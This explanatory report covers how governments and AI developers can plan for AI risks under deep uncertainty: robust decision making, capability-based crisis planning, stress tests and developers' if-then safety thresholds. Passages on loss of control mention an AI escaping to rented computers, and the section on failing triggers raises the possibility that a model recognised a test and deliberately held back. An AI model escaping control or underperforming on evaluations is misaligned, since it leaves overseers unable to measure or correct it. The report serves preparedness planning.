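A government can't decide how to spend next year's budget from the takeover estimates for spreads F and S, 3.9 and 1.1 per cent, alone. It has to choose before anyone knows which spread is closer to the truth, and a plan that suits slow progress may work badly if progress is fast. *Decision making under deep uncertainty* is a family of methods for choices like this. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out one of these methods in a 2003 book for RAND. They call uncertainty deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

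Governments more often rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act" and cite British pandemic planning as an example of how it can fail. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, so in 2026 it would leave out superhuman AI in 2031, however harmful it could be.

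### Robust Decision Making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes's method starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. RAND's later accounts of Robust Decision Making give it five steps:

1. Agree with the people who have to decide what they want, what they could do, what they are unsure about, and how these connect.
2. Use a computer model to try each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
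3. Find the conditions that a plan's failures have in common.
4. Compare the plans, including what each one gives up to avoid failing.
5. Repair the plans or design new ones, and test them again.

The third step, which is the most distinctive, identifies the conditions under which a plan fails. Suppose a health ministry wants to pay hospitals to replace old software. The model might show that the plan nearly always works, except when free AI models catch up with the best ones within six months and hospitals take more than a year to install new software. The ministry can't do much about how fast free models catch up, but it can shorten the installation time.

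The ministry considers probabilities after it has identified the conditions that make the plan fail. It then only has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different plan. People who can't agree on a date for human-level AI may still be able to agree on that.

### Three plans and four verdicts

An invented example shows how the choice of decision rule matters. A government has a fixed budget and three plans. Under Plan A, it spends the whole budget on protecting against misuse, for instance by securing hospital networks. Under Plan B, it spends the whole budget on preparing for takeover, for instance by developing ways to detect and shut down a rogue system. Under Plan C, it splits the money between the two. The table gives each plan's loss in points, which include the harm that still happens and the cost of the plan.

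| Plan | Partial | Human-level | Superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harden against misuse | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| B: prepare for takeover | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| C: split the budget | 3 | 5 | 13 |

The worst-case rule chooses the plan whose largest loss is smallest. That is B, which never loses more than 10 points.

A second rule uses *regret*, the difference between a plan's loss and the loss of the best plan for that band. If AI turns out to be superhuman, the best plan is B, with a loss of 10 points, so a government that chose A has a regret of 20 − 10 = 10. Under this rule, the government chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. A's regrets across the three bands are 0, 1 and 10; B's are 4, 2 and 0; and C's are 1, 0 and 3. The government therefore chooses C, whose maximum regret is 3.

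The third rule weights each loss by its probability. Under spread S, the expected loss of A is:

(0.7 × 2) + (0.25 × 6) + (0.05 × 20) = 3.9

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 20 | 10 | 13 | B |
| Largest regret | 10 | 4 | 3 | C |
| Expected loss, spread S | 3.9 | 6.45 | 4.0 | A |
| Expected loss, spread F | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 | C |

The disagreement between the rules shows which guesses the decision depends on, so a planner should examine those guesses rather than pick a favourite rule. Under spread S, A beats C by only 0.1 points, and the figures in the table could easily be wrong by more than that. If the chance of human-level AI stays at 25 per cent, A is the best plan only while the chance of superhuman AI is below about 6 per cent. C is best from there up to about 46 per cent, and B is best above that. To choose between A and C, the planner only needs to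 judge whether the chance of superhuman AI is above about 6 per cent, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

Each rule also has a weakness. The worst-case rule depends only on each plan's largest loss, so it would still choose B if B's loss with partial systems rose from 6 to 9. Any mistake in the spread carries over into expected loss. Regret depends on which plans are on the list, so adding a plan can change the decision even if the rule rejects that plan. Suppose we add plan D, a moratorium on advanced AI, with losses of 9, 9 and 6. D's largest regret is 7, so the rule rejects it. But D reduces the best available loss in the superhuman band from 10 to 6. This raises C's largest regret to 7, and the rule now chooses B, whose largest regret is 4.

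Looking for a new plan, as in the fifth step, is often better. C's weak point is its loss of 13 with superhuman AI. If the government could reduce that to 10 by preparing a legal power to shut down data centres, at almost no cost, C would tie with B on the worst case. It would also have the smallest maximum regret and the lowest expected loss under both spreads (3.85 under S and 5.9 under F), so people who favour different rules could all accept it.

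### A pilot for government crisis planning

In a pilot completed in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried a related method on a much larger problem. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. Defence planners call this capability-based planning, where "capability" refers to the government's abilities rather than the AI's. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use.

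The pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Each class has three questions with two possible answers each. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the outcome, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. When several fitted, they took the most severe.

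This procedure forces planners to use varied scenarios. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national planning, but 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

The team then rated each capability in each scenario. The first three criteria are gates, with a yes or no answer:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
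- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

Two more criteria have three-point scales. Effectiveness measures how much the capability changes the course of the crisis, and externalities measure how much its use harms others. Shutting down every data centre in a country might score highly on both.

The team uses decision rules that set conditions for a capability to meet, rather than adding these ratings into a total. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, it counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, helps at least partly and doesn't cause severe harm. Under a stricter rule, it counts only capabilities that could decide the outcome.

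Only 13 of the 65 capabilities have ratings so far, each from one or two people, and the team treats the results as illustrations. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to end them. Mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries both did well under most rules. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive actions, which mobilising institutions met in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems met in 32 per cent.

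Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result survives a larger study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But their rules overlap. Four of the five accept any capability that is at least partly effective, and the one with a higher standard changed the order. The stable ranking is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be.

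The ratings also suggest where improvisation would fail. In 62 per cent of the pairings for loss of control, the scenario needed a capability that the government couldn't produce in time without preparation. The figure was 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible, since countries already have health agencies and computer emergency teams, but no country has an agency with experience of recapturing an escaped AI.

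The team acknowledges several limits. The ratings are informed guesses, because many of these things have never been done by any state. The "competent government" is generic and may be better or worse prepared than a real country. The method covers what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it. A full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements.

Counting scenarios has another limit. The team weights every scenario equally to avoid having to predict which ones will happen, but acknowledges that the mix of scenarios in the library then acts as a weighting. Suppose a library has eight scenarios in each of four classes, and a capability helps in all the cyber scenarios and no others. It helps in 25 per cent of the library. If someone adds eight more cyber scenarios, the figure rises to 40 per cent, even though the world is no more dangerous.

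Each scenario in the pilot's library could occur in at least two of the British government's five futures for 2030, but most fit Take-Off, the future with superhuman AI, better than Slow Burn. A planner who expects slow progress should therefore read the rankings with caution.

### A simpler test

A department without time for thousands of ratings can run a *stress test*, which some governments call wind tunnelling. The Government Office for Science's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a grid with policy options down the side and scenarios across the top. Participants mark each box "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work". In the office's facilitation worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*, they first discuss the scenarios and options, then test every option in every scenario, then review the results.

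The test can be quick. *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour session in which England's Environment Agency tested its monitoring plans, such as networks of sensors that send data in real time, against scenarios borrowed from a study of wireless technology.

The Government Office for Science left any intervention by the UK government out of its AI scenarios, so a policy under test isn't already part of the story. Here is how an invented grid might look:

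| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three leading developers let the government test models before release | Robust | Will not work. Many other developers have models nearly as good | Modify. Test before the company uses the model internally |
| Hospitals install urgent security fixes within 30 days | Robust | Modify. Attackers move faster, so shorten the deadline | Modify. Shorten it and practise working offline |
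| Grants retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI | Robust | Modify. More people need them | Will not work. AI is better at most of the new jobs too |

All three policies look good to someone who considers only Slow Burn. The boxes marked "Modify" are often the most useful because they lead to a specific change.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) says a stress test can also identify outside events that should prompt a policy change, and ways to watch for them. In the first row of the grid, such an event might be a fourth developer coming within six months of the leaders. DPMC warns that people are prone to confirmation bias when they run these tests. A team that has spent a year on a policy will tend to mark it "Robust", so it makes sense to ask someone from another department to argue for "Will not work".

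### If-then commitments

Watching for an event achieves little unless somebody has to act when it happens. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky argued for *if-then commitments*. Under such a commitment, if an AI model gains a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. People who expect that capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 can sign the same commitment, because it doesn't contain a date.

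With a reliable trigger, the government in the earlier example could start with plan A and switch to plan B when a warning came, instead of paying for everything at once. Suppose that in the superhuman band this approach loses 11 points if the warning comes in time and 20 if it doesn't. The original split loses 13 in that band, so switching does better only if the chance of a timely warning is at least 78 per cent.

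Developers' danger thresholds are the main if-then commitments in use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability. It also requires safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capability, because such a model could do harm before release. When OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity in April 2026, it added safeguards, set up a programme giving trusted users more access, and published the test results.

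In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown now depends on measures by rivals that others can verify. The policy still has thresholds, but crossing one no longer guarantees a pause. The researchers conclude that a company with duties to its shareholders can't be expected to hold back alone. All voluntary triggers have this weakness, since the pressure to ignore one is greatest when a rival is close behind.

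### Different triggers at different companies

Even if every company kept its promises, the same model could trigger safeguards at one and nothing at another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of the three main developers' policies:

| Developer | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, based on what the model can do | Five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |
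| Google DeepMind | Enough help with attacks to add severe expected harm | Progress "substantially accelerating" compared with the past |
| Anthropic | None | Twice the expected pace, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI bases its cybersecurity thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on how much harm the model would add. A model that can automate whole attacks could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if good defences limited the damage. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that it couldn't yet define a cyber threshold, and it dropped the category in version 3.0.

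Two models from April 2026 show how safeguard triggers can differ between companies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, according to Anterola and colleagues, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to trigger. GPT-5.5's classification did trigger safeguards at OpenAI. Both models had finished the AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range at least once, so a common rule based on completing it would have treated them alike. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that finishes the range even once within a set computing budget.

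The thresholds for AI research are closer than they look. Anterola and colleagues compare the extra progress each one implies:

extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × time

Anthropic's threshold of double speed, over a year, gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress. If "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, that threshold also gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. One proposal is for all developers to adopt at least the second threshold, which is five times the trend for at least three months, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index or something similar.

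They then applied it to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, or about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, so the model didn't cross the proposed threshold.

A company that kept up that pace for a year would gain 20 months of extra progress. If automation was the cause, the company would be well past Anthropic's threshold, but it would never have reached five times the trend. The proposed minimum is good at catching a sudden jump but could miss a long, steady acceleration. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the measure lags, because it shows progress that developers made before the new model could help them.

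A working threshold for biological weapons can't be proposed yet, because it would need a test that models haven't saturated, that several companies accept and that covers every stage of an attack, and no such test exists.

### Signs that a long timeline is wrong

Triggers can also apply to a planner's own assumptions. A government that plans for decades of slow progress should decide in advance what would change its mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs: AI completes several-week software projects without human help, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

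Both signs are already hard to judge. According to Anthropic's index for August 2026, the company had passed the second sign only if "substantially automates" includes work the AI does under close human direction, and not just work it leads.

The first sign has a similar problem. Depending on how METR treats cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is either less than two working days or more than six working weeks. Each sign needs a definition that settles such questions before the result comes in.

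Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", milestones that would set off a policy automatically, and would rather use milestones to structure regular reassessments. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

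This seems right for broad assumptions, but a review barely works as a trigger if officials can postpone it. One compromise is to make the review compulsory and leave its conclusion open. If AI passed either sign, the responsible minister would have to publish a new capability spread within 60 days or explain why the old one still holds.

The best trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of lost jobs, but only if the government has already built the system that delivers it, because new benefits and training schemes can take years to pass into law and set up.

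### How triggers fail

Tests often stop being informative before a decision is due. OpenAI acknowledges that models have saturated one of its main sets of questions about biological threats, so scores on it can no longer provide a warning. Other tests have the wrong threshold. On a test of practical virology, experts score about 22 per cent. GPT-4o already scored about 30 per cent in 2024, and the best models now score about 52 per cent. A trigger set at the experts' level would have been reached years ago and would be no use for distinguishing between today's models.

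Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic runs trials that measure how much its models improve people's plans for biological work. It had set a twofold improvement as a warning level. Claude Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold one. Reviewers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues give two possible explanations besides a real decline. The trials were small, so the difference could be chance, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A precise threshold isn't much use as a trigger if the measurement can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

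When the evidence is unclear, a company may act because it can't rule a capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence. This is sensible, because an attack could happen while a company waits for proof. But outsiders may then learn more from the announcement about the company's caution than about its model.

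A trigger is weak if the company it binds can reinterpret it once a model arguably meets it. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading of its upper biological threshold, many models already provide "significant help" with novel weapons. It argued that this reading missed the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risks, but it would be revising the trigger after models had arguably met it.

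Disagreement about a threshold can also stop a group from acting together. Mengesha and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, where uncertainty about where a tipping point lies can block cooperation. If five governments agree to act when AI becomes "dangerous" and each defines the word differently, they can't act jointly until AI meets all five definitions.

Preparation may also take longer than the warning period. OpenAI went from its first High designation in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months. The High designation was a precaution, so the actual interval between the two capability levels may have been shorter or longer. But a hospital system that started a two-year security programme at the High designation would have been less than a third of the way through it by the Critical one.

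The remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. If the relevant ability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, the ability will double three times during construction, so the trigger has to go off at one eighth of the dangerous level. For a two-year safeguard, the fraction is one sixty-fourth. If tests run only every six months, the trigger has to be lower still, because the ability could pass it months before a test detects this. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' frameworks differ in how often they require tests and how large a margin they leave below each threshold.

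A trigger that early will sometimes be a false alarm, because progress could stall before the ability becomes dangerous. Planners can limit the cost by attaching cheap measures to early triggers and expensive ones to later triggers. A ministry might order an inventory of old hospital software when the ability reaches one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. It could start replacing the software at one sixteenth, which would still leave 16 months.

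A developer's trigger also leads only to action by the developer. If a model escapes to rented computers in another country, someone has to find it, get legal authority over the computers and switch them off. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting helps only if the recipient can act on it. In their ratings, a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance.

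### Whether robust plans spread effort too thin

A government that tries to prepare for every level of AI capability may not prepare well for any. Money spent on unlikely futures can't be spent on present problems. Sarma and colleagues note that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, or hold back the use of AI for defence.

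The pilot strengthens this objection. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government with half of them might have no effective response. In the example with three plans, C split the money and did well because half of it bought useful protection against takeover. If those preparations worked only when complete, C's loss with superhuman AI would be 20, the same as A's. No rule would then choose C, because B would win on worst case, on regret and on expected loss under spread F, and A would win on expected loss under spread S.

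A robust plan can concentrate money on a few measures that help in many possible futures, rather than dividing it equally among all of them. Coordination is a good place to start. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking which contacts it has with developers, regulators and allies. Both steps cost little, and in the past governments often didn't build such networks until a crisis had begun. Sarma and colleagues similarly favour technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050.

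A government that prepares only for the most likely future could be unprepared if a slightly different one arrives, as the influenza plans showed. Triggers reduce this risk by letting the government delay expensive, specialised measures until there is more evidence, provided it leaves enough time to build them.

If a response works only when complete, the government should fund all of it or spend the money elsewhere. If it can afford only six of the 12 capabilities that a scenario requires, it should choose the ones that would also help in other crises, and tell the public which scenario it isn't ready for.
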